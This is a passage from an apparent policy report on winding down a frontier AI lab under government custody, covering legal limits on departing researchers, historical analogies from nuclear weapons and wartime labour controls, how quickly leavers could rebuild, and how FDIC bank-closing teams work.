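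A California appeal court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* (Fybel, 2002). According to the opinion, Douglas Whyte managed Schlage's lock sales to Home Depot. He accepted a similar job at Schlage's main competitor, attended confidential Schlage meetings two days later, and resigned nine days after that. When a court ordered him to return any secret information, he handed over a bag of shredded paper and sixteen destroyed disks.

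The appeal court accepted that some of Schlage's pricing information was secret, but it found too little evidence that Whyte had misused it or threatened to. It held that barring him from his new job because of what he knew would have created a non-compete clause after the fact, so he kept the job.

Shoemaker (2025), in *How the FTC Ban on Noncompetes Will Impact Use of the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, found a related reason in other states. Many courts think an employer who wanted protection from competition should have put it in the contract. She argued that some of them might use the doctrine more if the FTC banned noncompetes. The ban failed, so her prediction hasn't been tested nationally. But California had banned noncompetes long before, and its court still refused the doctrine.

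#### Proving what the secret is

A custodian would also need detailed technical knowledge to sue. Under *Whyte*, an employer must describe its secrets precisely enough to separate them from the general knowledge of people in the trade. The court rejected "information about Schlage's new products" as too broad, and "how to train a large model" would fail for the same reason. The custodian would need a list of particular techniques, which the researchers it wanted to sue would be best able to write.

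Courts can do more when someone takes files. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, of stealing code to take to OpenAI. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave him three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for inspection. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information.

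The restraining order against Li barred him from a job, but it is a weak precedent for a custodian. Li's lawyer had conceded that the judge would issue it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). It was to expire after five weeks unless the judge or the parties extended it. More importantly, the restriction depended on the files Li was accused of taking, so an engineer who took none would have nothing to delete, however much he remembered.

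xAI also sued OpenAI and lost twice. In February 2026 the same judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the case because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported. She dismissed an amended version in June and did not let xAI try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. A custodian could therefore watch eight researchers join the same rival and have no case against it.

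A company with better evidence can expect a court order protecting its information. In April 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction in a dispute between two companies that supply data to AI developers, one of which had hired an employee from the other. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) described an order against using, disclosing or destroying the data, and did not mention any restriction on the employee working for the new company.

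### Secrecy under the Atomic Energy Act

A state can restrict what people share or where they work without running the company that employs them. The strictest American example is the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954.

The Act covers information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if they have never worked for the government, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Passing it to someone without clearance can be a serious crime. A weapons designer may resign and join a bank or a university, but may not share this information with her new colleagues.

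The government tested this power in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

An AI equivalent of nuclear secrecy law would need a new statute, and someone would have to define what counts as secret. American nuclear research began in government laboratories under wartime secrecy, whereas companies in several countries already know a great deal about training large models, and much of it has been published. A broad definition would cover things that thousands of engineers already know, and might prevent safety researchers from warning other labs about a dangerous method. A narrow definition would work better, but officials would have to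 understand the lab's unpublished research well enough to write it.

Ordinary classification, which presidents govern by executive order, covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. A federal custodian could argue that a lab's research came under government control at the takeover. If so, custody would bring the power to classify that research, which the lab never had, and it would not be entirely true that a custodian gets only the firm's rights. But courts often treat a receiver as standing in the failed firm's place, not as the government, so the argument could easily fail. Classification also would not cover a rival that discovered the same method independently.

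### Export controls on knowledge

Export controls apply to know-how as well as goods. If a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence. Permanent residents and published research are exempt.

Suppose the Commerce Department put certain training methods on its export control list. An American researcher who moved from the closing lab to a rival could not freely explain those methods to foreign colleagues there. This would inconvenience the rival, since the field has so many foreign staff. But she could still explain everything to her American colleagues, so the rule would not stop the research.

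In October 2022 the department restricted people's work more directly, by requiring US citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to develop or produce certain advanced chips in China, even if they used no American technology. A similar rule could stop American researchers from helping frontier labs abroad. But the department can restrict what Americans do abroad only for particular uses, such as weapons and military intelligence, so it would probably need wider authority from Congress to cover AI development in general. Stopping researchers from joining domestic rivals would require another law, since moving from one San Francisco lab to another is not an export.

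### Wartime job controls

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States both tried to stop skilled workers from leaving important jobs.

Britain's Essential Work Order of March 1941 restricted workers' right to leave their jobs. The Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, could list a workplace as essential. Its workers then needed permission from a government official, called a National Service Officer, to leave, and its managers needed permission to dismiss them except for serious misconduct. In return, the employer had to meet standards for pay and welfare and guarantee a minimum wage even when there was no work. Either side could appeal. A worker who left without permission could face prosecution.

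The United States never went that far. President Roosevelt set up the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to direct workers to the industries that needed them. Under its local plans, someone who wanted to move from one essential job to another generally needed a "statement of availability" from the old employer or the public employment service. The commission relied on the next employer to turn away people who lacked the statement, and could not itself force anyone to stay. In January 1944 Roosevelt asked Congress for a law letting the government direct civilian labour, but Congress never passed one.

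The British order would be a poor model for a wind-down in the United States. A similar order could be challenged under the Thirteenth Amendment, and the British one kept people at work, whereas a lab's custodian may have no work for them. The American approach is more useful because it puts the duty on the new employer. A modern version could require any company that trains models above a certain size to get a permit before hiring anyone on an official list. Officials would only have to check a few large companies, which would have far more to lose than an individual engineer.

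Congress would have to pass a law to set this up. The 1942 commission had emergency powers and the goodwill of employers who were short of workers and disliked losing them to each other. An AI company that wanted to hire a closed lab's training team would not offer the same goodwill.

### China's travel limits

China already restricts the movement of some AI researchers. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long required this of nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. Officials had now extended the requirement to private companies and begun choosing people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

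The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that China extended the approval requirement in September to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the ministry concerned did not comment.

The published rules are narrower. From 15 September 2026, China can ban a citizen from leaving the country if they break its technology export rules and this endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that threatens national security can face a ban of six months to three years after returning. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Chinese internet regulator said the measures were not aimed at ordinary travellers.

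China limits these people's travel to keep them working on AI. The limits do not stop a researcher from moving between two Chinese companies, so on their own they would not help a government that wanted the work to end. They may also encourage people to leave sooner. The Straits Times noted that engineers with international ambitions might have to go abroad earlier in their careers. A Western government that spent months debating an exit ban could expect the same response from the researchers it most wanted to keep.

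The US government can revoke a citizen's passport on national-security grounds, as the Supreme Court held in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. But a foreign researcher travels on her own country's passport, which the US cannot revoke. If her visa depends on her job and she loses that job, she normally has at most 60 days to find another employer, change her status or leave. A custodian that dismissed a lab's foreign specialists could therefore force them out of the country without meaning to.

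### Liberty and emergency

The main civil-liberties objection to all these powers is that they restrict people who have done nothing wrong. An industry ban, at least in banking, requires proof of misconduct, but a training specialist would be put on an official hiring list because of knowledge she had gained in a job that was legal when she took it. An official could also use the list to punish a researcher for criticising the wind-down, and she would struggle to show that this was why she had been added.

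The Supreme Court reasoned in *Pollock* that employers have less reason to treat employees well if those employees cannot leave. This adds to the objection, since it would be as true of a government custodian as of a Florida landowner. Resignation is also one of the few ways a lab's staff can show the public that they think the custodian is being reckless.

Supporters of such powers can reply that governments have demanded far more in emergencies. The Supreme Court upheld military conscription in 1918 and rejected the argument that it was involuntary servitude. If a state can send a 19-year-old to fight, it seems odd that it cannot tell a well-paid engineer to work on something else for a year. She would lose some income and perhaps some standing in her field, but she could live where she liked and take almost any other job.

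The comparison is fair about the size of the burden, but less convincing about how a government would know whether an emergency existed and when it had ended. In 1941 everyone in Britain could see that there was a war. The danger from a lab's next model would be a prediction, which the officials asking for the power might not be able to check, and people may never all agree that the danger has passed. This is a good reason to prefer a narrow, temporary ban on certain work to a ban on resigning or leaving the country, and to make the government justify each renewal.

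### What new legislation would have to say

A statute banning AI researchers from working elsewhere in the industry could define the forbidden work by the computing power involved. A ban on "working for a competitor" would be too broad, because it would stop a training lead from designing medical software at Google. It might also miss some work it should cover, such as advising a new company that did not yet count as a competitor. Legislators would also have to decide whether the ban covers giving advice.

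The law should leave listed people free to resign and place most of the penalties on companies that employ or consult them without a permit. That would avoid much of the constitutional difficulty. Companies would need a way to check whether a candidate is on the list, but publishing it would help foreign recruiters find the people on it.

The statute would also have to override California's law explicitly, or the first researcher to receive an order would challenge it under section 16600. If the custodian were to use the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop anyone from taking a job, that Act's restriction on such orders would need an exception too.

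The length of the ban should depend on how long the knowledge stays dangerous, which nobody can measure well. In *Whyte*, Schlage claimed that most of its pricing secrets stayed useful for two years. According to Nolan, DeepMind has held back some sensitive AI papers for six months. A first term of one year, with pay, would be a reasonable guess. An independent tribunal could then extend the ban for a particular person if the government showed that her knowledge was still ahead of what other labs had published.

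Researchers would need written exceptions that let them report dangers to regulators and legislators, publish safety findings that do not reveal how to train a stronger model, and answer questions from other labs in an emergency. Foreign staff would need permission to remain in the country after their jobs ended. To cover work abroad, Congress could extend the licensing rule the Commerce Department used for chips in 2022, but the rule would not bind a foreign researcher who had gone home.

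Congress could apply any of these provisions to specialists at every frontier lab and leave the companies in private hands. Custody would give officials access to the personnel files and experiment logs they would need to work out who belonged on the list.

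## What departing researchers could rebuild

A researcher who resigns from a lab that a custodian controls leaves the weights, code, data, computers and money with the custodian. She still has her memory of the lab's methods, skills she may never have put into words, and friendships with colleagues who might follow her. How quickly she could restart the research depends mostly on where she goes next.

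### What sets the pace

The training lead from the earlier example remembers which experiments failed and can tell early on that a training run is going wrong, though she might struggle to explain how she knows. But she has never done the whole job herself. Other people prepared the data, and others kept tens of thousands of chips working together.

A researcher who left for a start-up would have to replace everything the custodian kept. She could rewrite the code, perhaps more neatly, and collect much of the data again from the internet. Openly published weights would give her a model to experiment on, though probably not one that matched her old lab's best. Chips would be harder to replace because they cost so much. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, $1 billion pays for about 46,000 chips for a year and leaves nothing for salaries.

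A start-up can do some of these jobs at the same time, so the slowest one sets the pace. Let *c* be the months it needs to obtain chips, *d* the months it needs to rebuild code and data, and *t* the months it then spends training and testing the model. The total is

max(*c*, *d*) + *t*

If *c* is 6, *d* is 9 and *t* is 6, the start-up needs 15 months. Hiring more programmers could cut *d* to 6 and save three months. Cutting *d* further would save nothing, because the company would still be waiting for its chips.

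If she joined a rival lab instead, *c* and *d* would be close to zero. The rival already has chips, code and data, and lacks only what she knows, which she could apply to its next training run within weeks.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The history of the atomic bomb suggests how much a lack of experienced people slows efforts to copy a technology. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge as well as physics and drawings. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy.

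A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* sets out the evidence. The first plan for Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, allowed for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had expected the design to be easy once they had enough plutonium or uranium, but they met one engineering problem after another, such as how to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles.

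The Soviet Union had drawings but no people with experience of building a bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

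Britain's position was closer to that of researchers who leave an AI lab. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but they had to leave the written records behind. They compiled a manual from memory, with help from Fuchs, who had kept some papers. Copying the bomb still took Britain five years. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it, because none had done that job in America. A dozen people leaving one department of an AI lab would have similar gaps in their knowledge.

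The dates make know-how look more important than it was. Both countries also had to build the plants that made their plutonium, and MacKenzie accepted that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Other parts of the British government were also slow to release skilled staff.

The Livermore laboratory in California, which opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, avoids the first problem. It could use America's existing stock of nuclear material, and staff with the right clearance could read Los Alamos's data. But its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one did not destroy the tower that held the bomb. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955, partly because it chose to try a new design when it could have copied an old one.

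AI is probably easier to reproduce than nuclear weapons, because a copied computer file is exact, while two bombs built from the same drawings can differ. An AI researcher can also try an idea on a small model in a day or two, while weapons designers had to wait for a few expensive tests. The nuclear record therefore supports the general claim that difficult work takes time to reproduce, even for experienced people, but a custodian could not rely on it to estimate how many months departing researchers would need.

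### Whether dispersal destroys the skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, explains that tacit knowledge is lost when the people who hold it die, unless they pass it on. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft.

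The United States had only about 50 good weapons designers in the late 1980s, according to MacKenzie. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing everything he knew and gave up.

Weapons designers had already lost skill during a much shorter break. The United States stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left. The remaining designers came to trust their computer models too much. When testing resumed, they found they had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons.

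The two sociologists acknowledged limits to this claim. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which makes a second attempt easier to justify and fund. The nuclear power industry teaches some of the same skills, and someone content with a crude bomb might not need most of the craft. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a list of what a country needs for a bomb, including money, materials and capable institutions as well as scientists. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament means dismantling all of these together.

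Closing one lab would not eliminate the skill of training large models, because people elsewhere would still practise it. If 50 specialists left for five competitors, each competitor would learn some of the old lab's methods, but no single group could reproduce everything the lab did, which would slow any rebuilding of the original team.

Which effect matters more depends on what competitors are doing. If every lab has stopped training larger models, the custodian should welcome the team's dispersal to hospitals, banks and universities. If competitors are still training larger models and the closed lab was a year ahead of them, team members who joined those competitors could speed up the whole field. The government might then prefer the team to stay together in a start-up that had to wait for chips.

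### Silicon Valley Bank's staff at HSBC

HSBC, a British bank, hired some of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) most profitable staff soon after the FDIC seized SVB in March 2023. HSBC bought SVB's UK arm three days after the seizure. Within days it had also recruited David Sabow, who had run SVB's technology and healthcare banking in North America, according to a complaint that Banking Dive described. If so, he probably left while the FDIC was still in control and offering staff extra pay to stay.

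First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, bought most of SVB from the FDIC later that month. It sued HSBC and others on 22 May, according to Law360's *First-Citizens Bank and Trust Company v. HSBC Holdings plc et al* (2023). It demanded more than $1 billion and accused Sabow of a plan, called "Project Colony", to move the core of SVB's profitable business to HSBC.

First Citizens claimed that Sabow helped HSBC choose six senior bankers, who could persuade 35 more to follow. Claims Journal (2024) gives the total as 42 employees, about one in 200 of SVB's staff. The plan allegedly forecast a profit of $66 million in its first year and nearly $1.3 billion by its fifth. In an amended complaint, First Citizens added that HSBC's chief executive, Noel Quinn, had known about the plan. HSBC denied wrongdoing.

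In July 2024 Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed most of First Citizens' lawsuit, writing that the allegations against most defendants showed "only a failed bank and employees decamping to a better business opportunity", as quoted in XM's *Judge trims First Citizens claims that HSBC poached Silicon Valley Bank workers*. She also found that several defendants had too little connection with California for her to hear the claims against them. She let a contract claim proceed against Sabow, and trade-secret claims against him, HSBC's US bank and the former UK arm of SVB, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge largely dismisses First Citizen's $1B lawsuit against HSBC* (2024).

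First Citizens amended its complaint again, but in May 2026 the court dismissed most of the case, according to Weld (2026) in *HSBC Defeats Most Claims In First Citizens' Poaching Suit*. The court still lacked jurisdiction over some defendants, and the new complaint had not fixed the problems with the old one.

SVB kept operating after the bankers left. First Citizens Bank (2026) said in April that it had run SVB as a separate division for three years and would rename it later in the year. The loans and most of the staff had stayed, much as the mortgages did at Fannie Mae.

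HSBC's case is more worrying for an AI custodian. HSBC already had a banking licence, capital and an SVB business in London, so it needed only people who knew American technology companies and their owners. If First Citizens described the plan correctly, HSBC had to win over just six leaders to get the other 35. A custodian should therefore find out early whom a lab's staff would follow, because if one well-liked team leader leaves, the whole team may leave too.

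HSBC also argued that the bankers' employment status was unsettled at the time. A custodian could deny a rival lab that defence by telling staff on the first day who employs them and which contract terms still apply.

### Labs that leavers founded

AI researchers often leave large labs to start their own companies. The table compares four such companies. The figures for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab come mostly from Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*.

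| Company | People | Early funding | First competitive model | Later losses of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | About a dozen from OpenAI | $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022 | Claude, released in March 2023, about two years after the founding | A few researchers who started their own companies |
| Inflection, 2022 | About 70 staff by early 2024 | About $1.5 billion | Inflection-1, released in June 2023, a little over a year after the founding | Most of the staff, to Microsoft in March 2024 |
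| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | About ten staff when it raised its first $1 billion | $1 billion in its first year | No product by early 2026 | Co-founder Daniel Gross, to Meta in June 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | About 20 from OpenAI | $2 billion | None by January 2026, only a tool for adapting existing models | Co-founder Andrew Tulloch, to Meta; co-founder Luke Metz and technology chief Barret Zoph, to OpenAI |

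How long departing researchers take to build a competitive lab depends on what counts as competitive. Anthropic had finished a version of Claude by the summer of 2022, about 18 months after its founding, but held it back. It did not claim to have beaten OpenAI's best model until March 2024, about three years after its founding.

Anthropic is the clearest example of departing researchers rebuilding what they left. Its founders included several people who had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. They could do a lot with a few hundred million dollars because leading models were much cheaper to train at the time. A team that left a lab today would need far more computing power to catch up.

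Well-known researchers have seldom had trouble raising money. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised more than $1 billion for AMI Labs when it was a month old and had 12 employees, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which had hired 43 people (AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, relaying the Financial Times). World Journal's *AI人才掀出走創業潮 Meta、Google、OpenAI前員工狂吸創投資* reported that by spring 2026, investors had put $18.8 billion that year into AI companies founded since the start of 2025.

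Famous founders also attract former colleagues. David Silver left Google DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. In September 2026 the company added six people with the title of co-founder, some of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). According to World Journal, Ricursive Intelligence reunited the core of the DeepMind team behind AlphaChip, a system that designs computer chips.

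But many departing researchers do not want to rebuild their old lab. LeCun thinks language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a dead end. Silver's company is pursuing the methods DeepMind used to master games. Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil to work on biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. In July 2026 Miles Wang left OpenAI to start a drug-discovery company. The company, then still unnamed, was discussing a $2 billion valuation, as Dina (2026) reported in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*.

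These researchers chose to leave, some because their employers were neglecting the subjects they cared about. Investors told World Journal that the big labs had concentrated on language models and pushed other research aside. A wind-down would also release researchers who had been happy building larger language models, and more of them would presumably want to continue that work. The new companies are therefore weak evidence about what a closed lab's staff would do.

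A custodian could make harmless work more attractive to departing researchers. A researcher who leaves to find new drugs uses many of the same skills without rebuilding the lab. The government could offer companies doing such work grants or cheap computing time, on condition that they do not train general-purpose models above a set size.

### Joining a company that already has chips

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines lost co-founders to companies with far more computing power. Verdict reports that Meta had tried to buy both start-ups before it hired Gross from Safe Superintelligence and Tulloch from Thinking Machines. A large company can therefore still hire some of the people it wanted after a takeover fails.

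Microsoft did this on a larger scale with Inflection. In March 2024 it hired two of Inflection's three co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued as a much smaller company. The British competition authority later treated the hiring as a merger but did not block it. Merger law might therefore give a government some say when a whole team moves from a closed lab to a rival.

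Microsoft released its first large language model from the Inflection team in August 2025, 17 months after the team joined. It had plenty of chips, but it relied on OpenAI's models, and its contract with OpenAI limited what it could train. OpenAI faced no such delay with Zoph and Metz, who were returning to a company that already trained the largest models. A custodian should worry most about leavers who join an active frontier lab, then about those who join a rich company that isn't running one, and least about those who go to new start-ups.

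If a team moves within the country, the government can still inspect its new employer, restrict its training runs or require a hiring permit. These powers are much weaker abroad. H Company, founded in France in 2023 by former DeepMind employees, raised $220 million, though three of its five co-founders soon left. The United States can restrict exports of the advanced chips that a foreign start-up like this needs, but an established foreign lab that already has chips would need only the researchers.

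No country in the history of nuclear weapons gained an intact team of experienced bomb designers from abroad. The Soviet Union had documents, and Britain had its own returning scientists, who had only part of the knowledge. An entire AI training team that moved to a well-equipped foreign lab would bring more useful knowledge than either country gained from these sources. That makes it more urgent to let foreign specialists stay in the country after their jobs end.

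### AI that does research

Research is becoming less dependent on researchers, which weakens an assumption behind all of this. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

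Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Code is only part of research, and a model can write most of the lines while people decide what to build and check the results. The 26% covers work that Claude did under human supervision, so it doesn't show that the company could lose a quarter of its researchers without its research suffering.

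Even a smaller effect would change how a team rebuilds. In the earlier example, a start-up needed nine months to rebuild its code and data and six months to obtain chips. If AI halved the time needed for code and data to four and a half months, the total would fall from 15 months to 12. The team would still have to wait six months for chips, so programming any faster would bring no further gain. The team would also need chips to run the AI that does part of the research.

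AI assistance could let a smaller team attempt the work. If a job that used to need 50 engineers needed ten, a custodian that had persuaded 40 of the 50 to stay would have achieved very little, because the ten who left could do the job. They would need a strong model, however, and they would lose access to any unreleased model at their old lab on the day they resigned. A start-up could pay to use a public model, but the model's owner might refuse to help a competitor. An established rival has its own models, so AI assistance increases its advantage over a start-up.

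The custodian would also have to guard the weights more closely. If a model does much of a lab's research, anyone who steals the weights and has enough chips to run them gains much of the lab's research capacity. A custodian with a limited budget might then get more protection from spending on better security than from larger retention awards.

AI may also turn some tacit knowledge into records. MacKenzie noted that the line between written and unwritten knowledge shifts as people build their skills into machines. When a researcher asks an AI system to investigate a failed training run, the system's logs may preserve the diagnosis, including steps she would never have thought to write down. These logs help the custodian, which owns them, and would also help anyone who copied them.

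Courts have begun to deal with departing employees who take AI tools with them. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), a California judge found in July 2026 that a former employee and his new company had broken a court order by continuing to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. They had built some of the agents with his old employer's information or left them with access to it. A custodian could use a similar order against a leaver's software even where the law on non-competes and secrecy would not let it stop her from taking a job.

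Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that good tools do not make experts unnecessary. Before 1991 it bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and other equipment that earlier programmes had to invent. It still had no finished bomb design, and a shortage of skilled staff was one of the main reasons. Unlike this equipment, an AI model can explain its suggestions and correct some of its own mistakes, so the comparison will become weaker as models improve.

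### Whether seizing one lab only moves its work

A closed lab's researchers could not work equally well everywhere, so the objection that they would simply carry on elsewhere is right only in some circumstances.

A simple calculation shows what it leaves out. Suppose five labs are equally large, and that the research they can do together is proportional to

*P*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*)

where *P* is the number of researchers, *K* is the number of chips, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when researchers matter more. The government seizes one lab and switches off its chips, and all its researchers move to the other four. *P* stays the same, while *K* falls by a fifth.

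| How much researchers matter (*a*) | Fall in total research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 18% |

If AI takes over more of the research, *a* should fall, because AI runs on chips. Switching off a lab's chips would then slow the field more, and the departure of its staff would matter less. The formula is only a rough guide. It leaves out the months people lose in changing jobs and the experiments that rival labs often duplicate. It also leaves out the secrets researchers take with them, which could cancel out the whole slowdown if their old lab was well ahead.

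How much departing researchers could rebuild depends on whether a rival can get the lab's chips. A lab that rents its chips from a cloud company has no power over them once the contract ends. If the custodian cancelled the contract to save money, the cloud company could rent the same chips to a rival the next week. If the researchers had moved there too, the objection that they could rebuild their work elsewhere would be almost entirely right. To prevent this, the custodian would have to keep paying for idle chips, use them for safety research, or get a law that limited what the next customer could do with them.

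Customers would move too. A hospital that had paid the closed lab would have to pay a competitor for a similar service, and the competitor could spend the extra income on its next model. The custodian could delay this by keeping the old service running, but a wind-down eventually has to end that service.

The objection fails most clearly when the government limits large training runs at every lab in the country, because departing researchers could then resume the work only abroad. How much they could do there would depend on how many chips their new employers had. An agreement with the other countries that have frontier labs would prevent most of that work.

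Seizing one lab could also work without a general halt if its large lead came from its computers or its unreleased model rather than from what its staff knew. Researchers who left would find nothing equivalent at a rival and would have to wait for it to catch up. But if the lead came from a few methods that a specialist could explain in an afternoon, rivals might catch up before the takeover ended.

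Even a temporary delay might be useful. If departing researchers needed a year to rebuild what they had at the lab, the government could spend that year negotiating a wider halt or testing the closed lab's models. The government would have to start immediately, because some staff would have job offers within a week.

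## The standing staff that bank receivers rely on

The FDIC could make its retention offer to Silicon Valley Bank's staff on the night of the takeover because it already had a standing resolution staff, meaning permanent officials whose job is to take over and close failed firms.

These officials are experts in takeovers. They know how to secure a bank's records on a Friday evening, work out what it owns and owes, find a buyer and pay depositors. Running a bank takes different skills, such as deciding whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The FDIC relies mostly on the failed bank's employees, managers it hires and the bank's eventual buyer for those skills.

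### The closing team

Two FDIC divisions do most of this work. The Division of Resolutions and Receiverships sells failed banks and manages whatever the buyers don't take. The Division of Complex Institution Supervision and Resolution monitors the largest and most complicated institutions and plans for their failure.

When a bank is about to fail, the FDIC puts together a closing team. The table lists the team's main roles, taken from a 2011 internal manual that the FDIC (2017) released in part after a freedom-of-information request. The last column suggests the nearest equivalent at an AI lab.

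| Role | Work at a failed bank | Nearest equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-in-charge | Plans the takeover and makes the decisions on site | The same |
| Closing manager | Chooses the team, buys equipment and answers the press | The same |
| Financial manager | Checks every account and draws up a closing balance sheet | The same |
| Claims agent-in-charge | Pays insured depositors and notifies creditors | Notifying creditors and customers |
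| Asset manager | Lists the bank's loans | Listing the chips, the data and every copy of the weights |
| Investigator-in-charge | Looks for negligence by directors, officers, accountants and others | Looking for concealed incidents and broken rules |
| Capital markets manager | Values securities and advises on selling them | Judging what each model can do and how dangerous it is |

Other members handle the branches, buildings, payroll, computer systems and legal questions. The closing manager decides how many people to send, based mainly on the size of the bank, the number of branches and the kind of sale.

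Someone experienced in closing banks could probably do the first four jobs at an AI lab after a short briefing. The asset manager and the investigator would need help from engineers, and a bond specialist could not evaluate an AI model.

### From the first warning to the last claim

The regulator that licensed the bank warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. If the bank is running out of capital, the FDIC then has up to about 90 days to prepare. It sends staff to the bank to copy the accounts and collect details of the loans, deposits, contracts and computer systems. The staff also meet the bank's directors and ask them to let possible buyers inspect the books.

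The FDIC hires outside specialists to value a sample of each type of loan. It puts the failing bank's records in a secure online data room, invites healthy banks to look at them, and collects sealed bids, ideally a week or two before the closing. The law normally requires it to accept the bid that costs the deposit insurance fund least. The FDIC does all this in secret because a rumour could start a run on the bank.

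On closing day, the regulator revokes the bank's licence and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The closing team takes possession of the premises and records, and the buyer usually reopens the branches on the next business day.

Even at this stage the team relies heavily on the bank's own staff. According to the FDIC manual, the financial manager's team interviews them to find out what each account was for and directs their work on the final figures. The receiver-in-charge decides which of the bank's accounting tasks come first. At least two more senior team members then review each piece of work. This is sensible because the bank's staff know more than their supervisors, but it works only if the supervisors can recognise a wrong answer.

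The work continues for years after the sale. The receiver has to sell the assets the buyer did not want, decide creditors' claims and sometimes sue the people who caused the failure. At the end of 2025 the FDIC still had 44 open receiverships with about $24.3 billion in assets, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026).

### What makes the expertise possible

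#### Frequent practice

The FDIC handled more than 1,600 bank failures in the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s and another 489 from 2008 to 2013, according to *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of its official history. In 2010 it was resolving about three a week. At that rate, a new employee could take part in a dozen closings within a few months and see most of the common mistakes.

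This practice comes in bursts, however. No insured bank failed between mid-2004 and February 2007. During the quiet years the FDIC simulated failures of large banks to find out what would go wrong, and these exercises led it to write new rules on the records banks must keep. An agency for AI labs might only ever close one lab, so its staff would get nearly all their practice from exercises.

#### Standard records and early access

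Every American bank keeps a general ledger and reports to its regulators in a common format, so a closing team can use the same forms and checklists in Ohio as in Florida. Examiners also visit banks regularly before they are in trouble, so when one fails, the government already knows something about its loans and managers.

Examiners do not catch everything on these visits. Pulaski Savings Bank, a small Chicago bank, failed in January 2025. FDIC examiners had inspected it on schedule and identified weaknesses in its management since 2017. Yet the bank owed depositors at least $20.7 million that was missing from its main financial system, a large sum for a bank with about $46 million in assets. The FDIC Office of Inspector General reports an estimated loss of $28.4 million to the insurance fund.

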